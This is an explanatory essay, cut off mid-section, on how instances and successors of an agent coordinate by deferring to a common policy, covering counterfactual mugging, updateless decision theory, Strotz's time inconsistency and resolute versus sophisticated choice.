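# How branches, successors and separate agents coordinate by deferring to a common policy

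## Why instances of one agent can fail to coordinate

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. An agent is anything that picks actions to pursue some aim, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Textbook problems usually give the agent one choice at one moment, but real agents choose repeatedly, and some exist, or could have existed, in several versions that each face their own choice.

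An *instance* is an agent at one time, in one course of events or in one copy, facing one choice. A person who makes a plan on Sunday is one instance, and the same person looking at the plan on Tuesday, tired, is another. Two copies of a program that run at the same time and cannot communicate are also two instances. So are the agent who sees a coin land heads and the agent who would have seen tails, although only one of them will ever exist.

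A *branch* is one way things could have gone for the agent, marked by what the agent observes there. A *successor* is a later instance of an agent, or a new agent that it builds or modifies. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), a mathematical paper on when an agent would leave its later selves unmodified, uses similar terms. An "agent-moment" is the agent at the point of a single decision, and an "agent-over-time" is a collection of such moments under one identity.

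Instances often cannot communicate, but they can share a rule. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. Formally, if O is the set of possible observations and A(o) is the set of actions available to the agent when it observes o, a policy is a function π that picks one action π(o) from A(o) for every o in O. Demski and colleagues count memory as part of the observation, so "press green unless you remember pressing red" is also a policy.

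An agent can judge a policy before or after it makes an observation. An *ex ante* judgement uses the agent's *prior*, the probabilities it holds before the observation. It averages the policy's results across all branches, weighting each branch by its prior probability. An *interim* judgement is one that a single instance makes after it has observed something and revised its probabilities, often ruling out branches that conflict with the observation.

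These terms let us distinguish two failures that look alike from outside. Sometimes the instances want the same outcome but miss it because none of them can tell which of several good combinations the others will choose. At other times they know all they need to know, but the policy that is best ex ante leaves one instance worse off, and that instance, knowing which branch it is in, gets nothing in return.

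### Shared aims, mismatched choices

The discussion under the forum post *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* gives nearly the smallest possible example of a mismatch. Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons. They each win $100 if both press button 1 and $200 if both press button 2. If they press different buttons, they get nothing.

Alice's and Bob's interests don't conflict, but Alice's best choice still depends on what she expects Bob to do. Suppose she thinks he will press button 2 with probability q. Her expected payoff is then $200q from button 2 and $100(1 − q) from button 1, so button 2 is better only if q is above 1/3. If each thinks the other is more than 2/3 likely to press button 1, both will press it, confirming their predictions, and each will get $100 instead of $200. This is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which nobody can gain by changing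 only their own choice. If the smaller prize were also $200, the prizes would give them no reason to expect one button over the other.

Demski and colleagues describe the same problem within a single agent. An experimenter offers the agent a red button and a green one, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is now its second turn, and offers the buttons again. Green both times pays $10, red both times pays $5, and a mixture pays nothing. The agent knows these terms throughout. If it considers only the current press and believes that its other instance probably chose red, pressing red is sensible, and the agent ends up with $5 instead of $10. Telling the agent that it is on its second turn contributes to the failure, because the two instances then observe different things and neither can assume that the other's press will match its own. Demski and colleagues point out that if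 the two choices looked identical from the inside, the agent they describe would choose green every time, because it could treat the press as one decision carried out twice.

Distrust can produce a similar pattern over a lifetime. The essay *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* describes Dean, who thinks of himself as hard-working and would get more done if he went to bed early. He stays up because he does not believe that tomorrow's Dean would work hard even after a good night's sleep. Charlie, in the same essay, stays up because she feels guilty about resting after an unproductive day. The late night then ruins the next day's work, and no instance of her is willing to be the one that takes the evening off.

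The essay also gives a formal version, in which an agent is a sequence of instances that share one reward function. Each instance sees the history so far, makes one choice, and has beliefs about what its successors will do. The essay then constructs an agent whose instances predict their successors correctly and choose their best action given those predictions, but which still collects less reward than it could. The instances keep to a routine because each expects its successors to respond to any departure with endless punishment. The construction is extreme, and the essay acknowledges that once one instance had broken the routine, its successors might not want to carry out the punishment. Still, it shows that a shared aim and accurate predictions are not enough for coordination.

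Alice and Bob cannot talk beforehand. If they could agree on button 2, neither would have any reason to break the agreement.

### Counterfactual mugging

Talking would not help with the other failure. The standard example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), and Demski and colleagues retell it with smaller stakes. Omega, a stock character who predicts people perfectly and never lies, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega gives the agent $100 only if the agent would have paid on heads. The agent knows all of this.

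| Policy | Heads (probability 0.5) | Tails (probability 0.5) | Value ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$10 | +$100 | +$45 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. (Nesov used a $100 payment and a $10,000 reward, with heads and tails swapped, which gives $4,950.) But an instance that has seen heads can hand over $10 or keep it. It will get no money back, and no other instance exists to receive the $100.

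The same formula gives both verdicts. If h is the probability of heads, the policy of paying is worth 100(1 − h) − 10h dollars, which is positive when h is below 10/11. Under the prior, h is 1/2 and the policy is worth $45. The instance that Omega asks for money sets h at 1, and the value drops to −$10. The agent values money as much as it did before the toss, so the verdict changes only because the probability does.

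Nesov's problem rules out two ordinary reasons to pay. The agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed, so it cannot sign a contract beforehand with a third party, agreeing to lose $1,000 if it ever refuses Omega's request for $100. Such a contract would make paying cheaper than refusing, even after the toss. Nesov also stipulated that Omega will never return. As LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* explains, an agent that expected further rounds could pay now to improve its chances of the large prize next time.

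Which policy is best ex ante depends on the prior, as one comment on Nesov's post illustrates. It introduces a second being, No-mega, who rewards exactly those people who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, and that No-mega's reward is also $100. The paying policy, worth $45 when the prior leaves out No-mega, is now worth $45(1 − p). The refusing policy is worth $100p, so paying is better only if p is below 9/29, or about 31%.

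One might expect the answer on heads to depend on which of the two main theories of rational choice the agent follows. Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects. Under evidential decision theory, it should choose the act that would be the best news, meaning the one with the highest expected value given that the agent performs it. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the split to whether the states of the world that an agent weighs its acts against must be causally or probabilistically independent of those acts.

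The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes two isolated players who think exactly alike and know it. Each does better by acting uncooperatively whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. A player's cooperation is strong evidence that the other cooperates too, so evidential decision theory favours cooperating. But it doesn't affect what the other does, so causal decision theory favours acting uncooperatively.

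Under both causal and evidential decision theory, the instance that sees heads in counterfactual mugging should refuse to pay. Paying causes a loss of $10 and no gain. Paying is not good news either, because the agent already knows that the coin landed heads and would learn from paying only that it will be $10 poorer. The disagreement between the two theories therefore does not explain why, after the toss, the agent abandons the policy it would have chosen beforehand.

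In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz calls a plan rationally choosable if an agent that could settle all its acts in advance could rationally settle on it, and rationally implementable if the agent could rationally follow it at each point of choice. Under a principle of dynamic consistency, every plan with one property has the other. Paying Omega is choosable for an agent that could settle its plan before the toss, but it is not implementable under either theory.

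### Later selves that change their minds

Economists studying saving and spending encountered the conflict between the two standpoints long before anyone wrote about Omega. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) imagined a person who chooses the consumption plan that seems best today but remains free to reconsider it later. The person weights each future satisfaction by how far away it is. As time passes, the satisfactions get closer and their weights change, so the person generally abandons the original plan even if every expectation behind it comes true.

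Suppose a person gives a benefit d days away a weight of 1/(1 + d) and must choose between a benefit of 10 on Wednesday and one of 15 on Thursday. On Monday, the Wednesday benefit is worth 10/3, about 3.3, and the Thursday benefit is worth 15/4, or 3.75, so the person plans to wait. On Wednesday, the same benefits are worth 10 and 15/2, or 7.5, so the person abandons the plan and takes the smaller benefit.

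Strotz proved that plans of this kind are guaranteed to survive reconsideration only if the weights have the form k^t, which means discounting at a constant rate. With k = 0.8, Wednesday's person compares 10 with 15 × 0.8 = 12 and waits. Monday's person multiplies both numbers by 0.64 and reaches the same conclusion. Strotz called this the harmony case and thought few people are born discounting this way.

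Everyone else is in what he called an "intertemporal tussle", and he described two ways of living with it. One is precommitment, in which the person enforces their current plan by closing off later options or arranging a penalty for a future self who departs from it. His examples include Christmas savings clubs, which people join despite poor returns. The other is consistent planning, in which the person gives up their favourite plan and picks the best one their later selves will carry out, treating later disobedience as a constraint like a limited budget.

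Strotz deliberately left out uncertainty, so his case differs somewhat from Omega's mugging. His later selves weigh the same known events differently, whereas the instance that sees heads keeps its preferences but revises a probability. Shefrin (2025), a survey chapter on how economists model changing preferences, mentions an everyday case closer to the mugging, in which people decide today which risks they would accept tomorrow and then change their minds as the uncertain events unfold.

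Strotz compared a person over time to a family of brothers who take turns controlling an estate. Each brother cares about all of them but gives their interests his own weights. Strotz saw no neutral standpoint from which to decide whose weights should count, so he did not assume that the earlier self sees clearly and the later one is merely weak.

### What deference is

If the Wednesday self waits even though it would rather not and faces no penalty for refusing, neither of Strotz's remedies covers what it does. *Deference* is doing what a source prescribes because the source prescribes it, having accepted the source before knowing what it would prescribe. The source might be a policy, an earlier self, or a small program that several agents run.

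An instance that defers to a common policy complies without being threatened. By contrast, a person who sets three alarms across the bedroom gets up because staying in bed has become unpleasant, and an agent with Nesov's $1,000 contract pays Omega because refusing would cost more. Both would stop complying without the alarms or the contract.

Taking advice as evidence is easier to confuse with deference, since it also involves doing what someone else recommends. A walker who packs an umbrella because a forecaster predicts rain has changed her estimate of the chance of rain. If she learned from a better source that the day would be dry, she would rightly leave the umbrella at home. The instance that sees heads already knows how the coin landed and what paying will cost, and the ex ante policy adds no information that would lead it to expect the $10 back. If it pays because of the policy, it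 does so without changing its estimate of the consequences.

Instances can also agree without deferring. The psychological twins act alike because they reason alike, not because either follows the other's instructions. In Strotz's harmony case, a person carries out Monday's plan on Wednesday but would have chosen the same thing without the plan. Deference can be observed only when an instance's own judgement conflicts with the source or doesn't settle what to do, as with Alice and Bob when both prizes are $200. If both had accepted the rule "press the higher number", they could use it to choose at no cost to either.

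The condition about accepting the source beforehand excludes an agent that reads the verdict before deciding whether to be bound by it. Such an agent would follow the paying policy on tails, where it costs nothing, and drop it on heads. The condition also seems hard to meet in Nesov's problem, because the agent had no chance to accept any rule about Omega before the coin landed. But it could have accepted a more general rule, such as doing whatever it would have wanted to commit itself to, had it considered the situation in advance. Updateless decision theory starts from roughly that rule. The rule prescribes paying the $10 on heads, but that doesn't settle whether the instance facing Omega has good reason to follow it.

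## Choosing one policy for all instances

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory, or UDT, in 2009. Under most decision theories, an agent revises its probabilities after an observation and then chooses. A UDT agent keeps choosing by its prior, even after an observation has ruled out some of the branches the prior covers. An agent running UDT 1.0 chooses one action for the observation it has just made. An agent running UDT 1.1, which Dai introduced in 2010, chooses a whole policy and then takes the action that the policy assigns to its observation.

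Demski and colleagues write both versions as maximisation problems. In slightly simplified notation:

- UDT 1.0: on observing o, take the action a in A(o) that maximises E(u | π*(o) = a).
- UDT 1.1: find the policy π that maximises E(u | π* = π). On observing o, take the action π(o).

Here u is utility, a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. E is the expected value under the prior, the vertical bar means "given that", and π* is the policy the agent turns out to have. Averaging over all branches, a UDT 1.0 agent estimates how well things would go if its policy gave action a for observation o, while a UDT 1.1 agent estimates how well they would go if it followed π everywhere.

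In the first formula, the observation o only marks which entry of the policy the agent is filling in and is not used as evidence. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Updateless Decision Theory* compares UDT 1.0 with evidential decision theory, which conditions on both the action and the observation. UDT 1.0 does not condition on the observation. In counterfactual mugging, the instance that sees heads therefore still counts the $100 in the tails branch, calculates that paying has an expected value of $45, and pays. A UDT 1.1 agent does the same.

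Both definitions look circular because the agent's policy appears in the calculation that determines it. Demski and colleagues propose resolving this with quines, programs that can reproduce their own source code. An agent built this way can reason about "the program that I am" before it knows what that program will output.

In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister sets out the calculation. The agent starts with a set of possible histories of the world, a utility for each, and a function M, called the mathematical intuition, that supplies probabilities. In UDT 1.0, M(X, Y, E) is the probability that history E would happen if the agent returned output Y on receiving input X. The agent multiplies each history's probability by its utility, adds up the results, and returns the output with the highest total. In UDT 1.1, M takes a complete mapping from inputs to outputs in place of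 X and Y. The agent can find the best mapping before any input arrives, and if it remembers that mapping, it never needs to calculate an expected utility again. Neither Dai nor McAllister explains how to construct M, and several of the disagreements below stem from that omission.

### The red and green buttons

Keeping the prior fixed removes the conflict between ex ante and interim judgement, but instances can still choose actions that fit together badly. In the memory-erasure problem with the red and green buttons, the agent gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing for pressing one of each.

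Suppose a UDT 1.0 agent assigns probability q to its other instance pressing green, and thinks its own press doesn't affect q. Green is then worth $10q and red is worth $5(1 − q), so green is better only if q is above 1/3. At q = 0.2, green is worth $2 and red is worth $4, so the agent presses red. If the other instance also assigns a probability below 1/3 to this one pressing green, both press red and the agent collects $5.

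A UDT 1.1 agent compares complete policies instead:

| First turn | Second turn | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Green | $10 |
| Red | Red | $5 |
| Green | Red | $0 |
| Red | Green | $0 |

It picks the first row and presses green on both turns. The probability q doesn't affect the choice, because supposing a whole policy fixes what both instances do.

Let g be the probability that the other instance presses green if this one does, and r the probability that the other presses red if this one does. Green is better whenever 10g is greater than 5r, which is true for any g above 1/2, whatever r is. So a UDT 1.0 agent gets this problem right if it believes its instances are closely linked. The formula doesn't guarantee that belief, even though the instances run the same program. It depends on the agent's prior.

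In a version on LessWrong, the two choices belong to different branches. An experimenter tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice between $10 and $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. An agent that treats the other choice as independent takes the $20 only if it thinks the other instance has more than a 1/3 chance of doing the same. A UDT 1.1 agent always takes the $20.

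*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* says that UDT 1.1 ensures an agent can "hunt stag with itself". In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a hare alone. Each should hunt the stag if the other will, but a hunter who doubts the other settles for a hare.

### Dai's counterexample

The problem that led Dai to UDT 1.1 is harder in one respect, because the instances have to do different things. Omega copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and tells each copy what it has done and which number that copy has. Each copy then chooses option A or option B without communicating with the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10. Otherwise, they get nothing.

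Dai had assumed that a UDT 1.0 agent would find the best policy anyway, because it takes into account that its instances run the same program. He then followed the reasoning of the copy that sees "1". That copy needs to know what choosing A implies about the copy that sees "2".

Perhaps choosing A implies that the other copy also chooses A. By symmetry, choosing B would imply that the other copy chooses B. Either choice then wins nothing, even though there is a way to win $10.

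Or perhaps choosing A implies that the other copy chooses B. By symmetry, choosing B would imply that the other chooses A. Both options seem to lead to $10, so the copy is indifferent and might as well choose A. But the copy that sees "2" can reason the same way, so it also chooses A and they get nothing.

Treating the other copy as independent doesn't help either. If each copy thinks the other will probably choose A, both choose B. They would do better if each tossed a fair coin, since they would then differ half the time and get $5 each on average.

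A UDT 1.1 agent chooses a policy before taking its number into account. It lists four policies: A for both numbers, B for both, A for 1 and B for 2, or B for 1 and A for 2. The last two each win $10, and the agent picks whichever comes first in its list, which here is A for 1 and B for 2. The other copy has the same list and the same tie-break rule, so it picks the same policy. Copy 1 therefore chooses A and copy 2 chooses B. Dai presented this as a fix for agents that share source code and preferences. The tie-break would not work for agents that ordered their lists differently.

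Some readers rejected the appeal to symmetry, because "1" and "2" are different inputs and M need not treat them alike. One reply gave an example of an M under which UDT 1.0 wins. With this M, copy 1 expects copy 2 to choose B whatever copy 1 does, so it chooses A. Copy 2 expects copy 1 to choose A whatever copy 2 does, so it chooses B. The reply also proposed that M in this game should be certain about the outcome, correct about what actually happens, and correct about what would have happened if someone had altered only the deciding copy's output. Only two versions of M meet all three conditions, and UDT 1.0 wins with either.

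Critics answered that the builder had put the right answer into M by hand. M is supposed to be a general method for working out consequences, and the problem gives no reason to expect one of the two winning arrangements over the other. The three conditions also guarantee less in other games. In effect, they require each copy to predict the other correctly and treat the other's choice as fixed, which is close to the definition of a Nash equilibrium. In the red and green game, an agent that presses red because it is certain its other instance will press red satisfies all three conditions but still gets $5.

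### Selecting an equilibrium or reaching one

When all instances have the same payoff, the best policy is always a Nash equilibrium. If one instance could do better by changing its own action, the policy with that change would be better overall, so the original would not be the best. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved a similar result for groups of identical agents in which any member can act for everyone. If the best strategy there randomizes responses to observations, the equilibrium is weak, meaning one agent can change its random choices without changing the expected result.

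Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, looked for a similar link in problems with predictors. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor puts $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it expects the agent to leave the second box. Causal decision theory normally favours taking both boxes, because the choice cannot change what the predictor has already done. But suppose the agent thinks it is 50% likely to be a simulation that the predictor is running to make its prediction. Then, even on causal grounds, taking only the closed box is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

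Cooper and colleagues prove that an agent following causal decision theory can endorse the policy that is best ex ante, given suitable beliefs about which instance it is. Their most general method requires the rest of the world to depend smoothly on the agent's policy. However, the agent may be able to endorse several policies in this way, so a policy it can endorse is not necessarily the best one.

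An equilibrium can also be a poor one, as pressing red twice shows. A commenter on *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* described UDT 1.1 as a way of selecting the best equilibrium. The original poster disagreed, using two games to argue that UDT 1.1 lets agents reach equilibria that UDT 1.0 cannot.

The first is Alice and Bob's button game. It has two equilibria in which neither player randomises, so the players need to select one. But the original poster thought UDT 1.0 could already do this. As the poster understood it, a UDT 1.0 agent looks for provable statements of the form "if all my instances that observe X take action a, the utility will be u". Alice and Bob run the same program and observe the same thing, so the agent can prove that pressing button 2 yields $200 and pressing button 1 yields $100, and it therefore presses button 2.

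In the second game, an experimenter tells each player which button to press, and the two instructions may differ. Both players win $500 if both obey, $100 if only one obeys, and nothing if neither does. Obeying is better whatever the other player does, so the game has only one equilibrium. Yet a UDT 1.0 agent that searches for proofs can get stuck. If Alice hears "press 1", she would like to prove that everyone who hears "press 1" and obeys will get $500. But the payoff also depends on Bob, who may have heard "press 2", and her statement doesn't specify what he does in that case. A UDT 1.1 agent can prove that following the mapping "press whichever button you are told to press" yields $500, because the mapping specifies both players' actions.

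The commenter reasoned about the games using probabilities and did not see why the second one needed UDT 1.1. Obeying looked better unless Alice believed that her obedience made Bob's less likely. Suppose Alice hears 1 and Bob hears 2, and let c be the probability that Bob obeys if Alice does, and d the probability that he obeys if she doesn't. Obeying is worth 100 + 400c dollars and disobeying is worth 100d, so even with the worst possible correlation (c = 0 and d = 1), obeying ties with disobeying. The commenter's exception matters when the prior also includes cases in which both hear the same number. An agent that thought obeying "press 1" meant disobeying "press 2" might then prefer to disobey "press 1" if it thought both players were more likely to hear "press 2".

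The commenter also doubted that UDT 1.0 had solved the first game. On the probabilistic reading, the agent presses button 2 only if it believes that Alice's and Bob's choices are suitably correlated, and UDT 1.0 does not systematically produce that belief.

Much of the disagreement therefore comes from two ways of interpreting "given that", which the red and green buttons illustrate. An agent that relies on proofs and knows it is on its second turn cannot prove what either button will pay, because the payoff depends on which button it pressed under a different observation. UDT 1.1 lets it reach the $10 equilibrium. An agent that relies on probabilities can always rank the two buttons, but it may rank red first and end up in the $5 equilibrium. For that agent, UDT 1.1 does select the better equilibrium.

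The original poster accepted that the distinction might become less clear under the probabilistic reading, and that nobody could tell until someone formalised the mathematical intuition. The poster also offered a variant of Dai's game meant to show that UDT 1.1 does more than break ties. In this variant, both copies prefer one of the two winning arrangements, so there is no tie. A proof-based UDT 1.0 agent still fails, because its own output doesn't determine any particular payoff.

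### The cost of a whole policy

A UDT 1.1 agent avoids these failures by comparing every policy, and the number of policies grows extremely fast with the number of choices. Consider an agent that makes ten successive choices between two actions, with a binary observation between each choice and the next. Each observation doubles the number of possible decision points, so there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 in total. A deterministic policy picks one of two actions at each decision point, so there are 2^1023 deterministic policies, a number with 308 digits.

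An agent that ran UDT 1.0 through the same ten choices would compare two actions each time, so it would calculate twenty expected values in all. An eleventh choice would add two more. Under UDT 1.1, an eleventh choice would raise the number of decision points to 2,047 and the number of policies to twice the square of the previous number.

Policies with similar actions can have different results, so the agent cannot safely skip any of them without knowing more about its environment. A predictor might reward one exact policy and punish all others, even those that differ only at a decision point the agent never reaches. If the chance of each observation can depend on the whole policy, the agent's prior needs a separate probability for every combination of policy and decision point.

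Demski and colleagues consider it infeasible to build powerful agents that choose every entry of a policy in one computation. They expect a realistic agent to do some new thinking when it faces a situation, as a UDT 1.0 agent does. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* describes a compromise, UDT 2, in which the agent represents policies as programs instead of tables and decides as it goes how long to think before settling on one. A short program can describe a policy that would need 1,023 entries as a table. But an agent that settles on a program quickly has to rely on the beliefs it has formed by then, which may be poor.

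### When instances can choose separately

An easier approach is to look for problems in which the instances can choose separately and still get the best overall result. If an agent wants to maximise a function f(x, y, z) that has the form f₁(x) + f₂(y) + f₃(z), it can pick the best x, y and z separately. The same holds for policies when each decision point contributes its own amount to the total.

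Counterfactual mugging has this form. If x is the probability of paying on heads, the expected value is 45x dollars, and the agent only needs to see that 45 is positive. For the red and green buttons, let x and y be the probabilities of pressing green on the first and second turns. The expected value is

10xy + 5(1 − x)(1 − y) = 5 − 5x − 5y + 15xy.

The last term multiplies x by y, so the effect of each choice depends on the other. Raising y by a small amount changes the value by (15x − 5) times that amount, which is positive only if x is above 1/3, the same threshold as in the earlier calculation. The second instance therefore cannot choose well without some estimate of what the first will do.

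An *affine* function is a constant plus a weighted sum of its inputs. If expected utility is an affine function of the policy, the effect of each action does not depend on what the agent does elsewhere, so UDT 1.0 finds a policy as good as the one UDT 1.1 finds. In the ten-choice example, the agent could build the best policy from 1,023 separate comparisons, but it would only need to make the ten for the choices it actually faced.

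In 2024, Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer on decision theory, proposed a related condition called *local affineness*. It concerns the probability of the next observation instead of the final utility. Let x(h′) be the probability that the policy takes the second of two actions at decision point h′. A binary environment is locally affine if, for every point h, the probability of observing 1 next has the form

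c(h) + the sum over all h′ of w(h, h′) × x(h′).

The weight w(h, h′) measures how much the choice at h′ influences what happens after h. If it is 0.03, switching from the first action to the second at h′ raises the probability of observing 1 after h by 3 percentage points, whatever the rest of the policy is. The condition still allows for predictors like Omega, because h′ may lie in the past or future of h or in another branch, but it rules out an environment that reacts only to a particular combination of choices.

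This makes the environment much easier to describe. Suppose one last binary observation follows the tenth choice, such as whether the agent has won. Without the condition, the agent may need a probability for each of 2^1023 deterministic policies at each of the 1,023 points. With it, the agent needs one constant and 1,023 weights at each point, or about a million numbers in total (1,023 × 1,024).

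Local affineness does not, however, guarantee that expected utility is affine. The probability of a whole history is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and multiplying affine functions can bring back terms such as x². Diffractor's example is a game in which the agent can take a safe reward worth 0.5 or fight a monster. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. The agent wins only if the monster is unprepared, and the probability that the monster is prepared equals p, the probability that the agent fights. Each step on its own is affine in p, but the expected utility is

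0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p².

This is highest at p = 1/4, where it equals 9/16. Always taking the safe reward yields 1/2, and always fighting yields nothing. Whether the agent should raise its probability of fighting depends on what that probability already is, so it can't settle even a single decision point without considering its policy.

When expected utility is not affine, an agent can still use an affine approximation. It starts with a guess about its own policy, works out how a small change at the current decision point would affect expected utility, and adjusts its policy in the direction that increases it. In the monster game, the agent becomes more likely to fight when p is below 1/4 and less likely when p is above 1/4. It can also skip the gradual adjustment and fight whenever it predicts that its chance of fighting is below 1/4, taking the safe reward otherwise. If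 it predicts itself well, its estimate should settle close to 1/4, and it should fight about a quarter of the time.

Repeated small improvements lead to a policy that no small change would improve, but it may not be the best policy. If the agent facing the red and green buttons starts with a 20% chance of pressing green on each turn, slightly raising that chance on either turn makes things worse, since 15 × 0.2 − 5 = −2. Small improvements therefore move it towards pressing red on both turns, which earns $5. Starting at 40%, they would move it towards pressing green on both turns, which earns $10. Diffractor thought it reasonable to expect this problem to matter less when there are a great many decision points, and so more directions in which to improve, but did not present this as a theorem.

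## Whether an instance should follow a policy it would now reject

An agent that has worked out the best policy may still end up in a branch where the policy costs it money and brings nothing back. The instance that Omega asks for $10 is in this position. The case for paying anyway has four steps:

1. The policy has the highest expected value ex ante.
2. An agent that could bind itself to the policy beforehand, at no cost, should do so.
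3. A sound theory of choice should not leave an agent in need of binding.
4. The instance should therefore follow the policy even though nothing binds it.

Soares and Fallenstein make a similar argument in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), using a story about blackmail. An honest researcher can predict what a wealthy trading program will do by reading its source code. She has written a virus that will cost her and the program at least $150 million each unless the program pays her $100 million within a day. Since she would lose money too, she releases the virus only if she is confident that the program will pay.

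A program whose policy is to refuse never faces the virus and loses nothing, while one whose policy is to pay loses $100 million. But once the virus is out, refusing costs at least $150 million and paying costs $100 million, so an instance that compares only those two losses will pay. Soares and Fallenstein think the instance should still refuse.

### Which policy is best

To say which policy is best ex ante, an agent needs a way to estimate what would follow from each one. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, separate the choice of method from updatelessness. An agent can treat its policy as evidence, trace the policy's physical effects, or suppose that its algorithm had a different output everywhere it runs. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, combines the third method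 with updatelessness.

MacDermott and colleagues compare the theories on three problems: Newcomb's problem, a transparent version of it, and a prisoner's dilemma between two agents with identical source code. In the transparent version, the agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor puts the million in the second box only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million.

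| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Identical twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateless evidential | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updatelessness makes no difference to the twins, who observe nothing before they choose. The updateless causal agent still defects because changing its own policy has no physical effect on its twin's policy. Two agents with the same prior can therefore both follow "the best policy ex ante" yet act differently.

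MacDermott and colleagues also point out that choosing a whole policy is not enough if the agent has already revised its probabilities. An instance that sees the million and then ranks policies by its revised probabilities will still prefer to take both boxes.

The answer can also depend on how early the agent imagines itself choosing. Cooper and colleagues describe a Newcomb predictor that relies on the agent's genes. Nothing the agent commits to after birth affects the prediction, so by causal standards taking both boxes is still the best policy. A causal agent would have to imagine choosing before it was born, when it could have picked its own genes, to favour taking one box.

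### Binding early and binding late

An agent can gain a lot by committing to a policy in advance. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that, with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, an agent that takes both transparent boxes can expect $11,000. If it could commit itself to leaving the $1,000 whenever it saw the million, it could expect $990,010. Both causal and evidential agents would accept that commitment if someone offered it early enough.

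Timing matters, however. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a causal agent about to meet a copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each and mutual defection is worth 1. Before the copying, the agent should rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change. After the copying, it should leave itself unchanged, even though its preferences are the same, because rewriting one copy does not physically change the other.

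Soares and Fallenstein make the same point with a variation on the virus case, in which the researcher has already taken the program's original source code when the program gets a chance to rewrite itself. By causal standards, a rewrite can no longer influence the researcher's prediction and can only stop the program from paying $100 million to avoid a $150 million loss. They calculate that a causal agent might even spend $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

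A causal decision theorist can therefore accept free binding against future predictions and reject it against past ones. A defender of the second step who extends it to past predictions has to assume that the program's choice and the researcher's model of it vary together in a way that matters for choice, which is already part of the two sides' disagreement.

Being able to bind oneself can even do harm, as Schwarz shows with a two-stage game in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*. In the first stage, the agent takes a closed box, takes both that box and an empty transparent one, or lets a fair coin decide between these two options. The closed box holds $100 only if a predictor expected the agent to choose it alone. The predictor can foresee the agent's choice but not the coin's result. In the second stage, the agent bets on whether the predictor correctly foresaw how many boxes the agent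 would take. Betting "correct" wins $25 or loses $75, and betting "incorrect" wins $75 or loses $25.

An agent that makes these choices separately can take one box, bet "correct" and collect $125. It has no reason to take both boxes at the first stage, because it expects to bet "correct" afterwards and would end up with only $25.

Suppose it can fix both choices at once. If it expects to take one box and bet "correct", it will believe the closed box holds $100. Taking both boxes and betting "incorrect" would then pay $175, so by causal standards it can't settle on its original plan. The only plan it can settle on is to toss the coin and bet "incorrect", which is worth $75 on average.

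Schwarz considers such cases unusual, and the result depends on judging plans by their causal effects. An agent that treated its plan as evidence would choose the $125 plan and lose nothing. Still, the phrase "at no cost" in the second step rests on an unstated assumption, because a predictor may respond to the agent's ability to bind itself as well as to the policy it picks.

### Sophisticated and resolute choice

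Philosophers and economists discussed binding long before UDT. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* explains that a sophisticated agent first works out what it will do at its last choice, then takes that act as given when it makes the choice before. Strotz's consistent planner reasons the same way.

Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute agent carries out a plan because it had adopted it, even when it would choose differently if starting afresh.

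Sophisticated and resolute people differ in how they handle the choice between a benefit of 10 on Wednesday and 15 on Thursday. A sophisticated person foresees giving in on Wednesday, so they either accept the smaller benefit or look for a lock that will hold them to waiting. The lock is worth up to about 0.42 to them, the advantage of waiting as valued on Monday. A resolute person waits without the lock and keeps the 0.42. McClennen defends resolute choice by appealing to this kind of saving.

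Resolute choice is a form of deference, but it applies only to plans the agent has actually adopted, whereas a UDT agent also carries out plans it *would* have adopted. Someone could therefore accept McClennen's position and still refuse to pay Omega, arguing that they never made a promise, even if they would have.

### Is needing to be bound a defect?

The argument depends mostly on its third step. MacDermott and colleagues support this step by observing that an agent can get the benefits of a commitment without making one if it acts as it would have committed itself to act. If the predictor foresees that the agent will reason this way, the million will usually be in the box.

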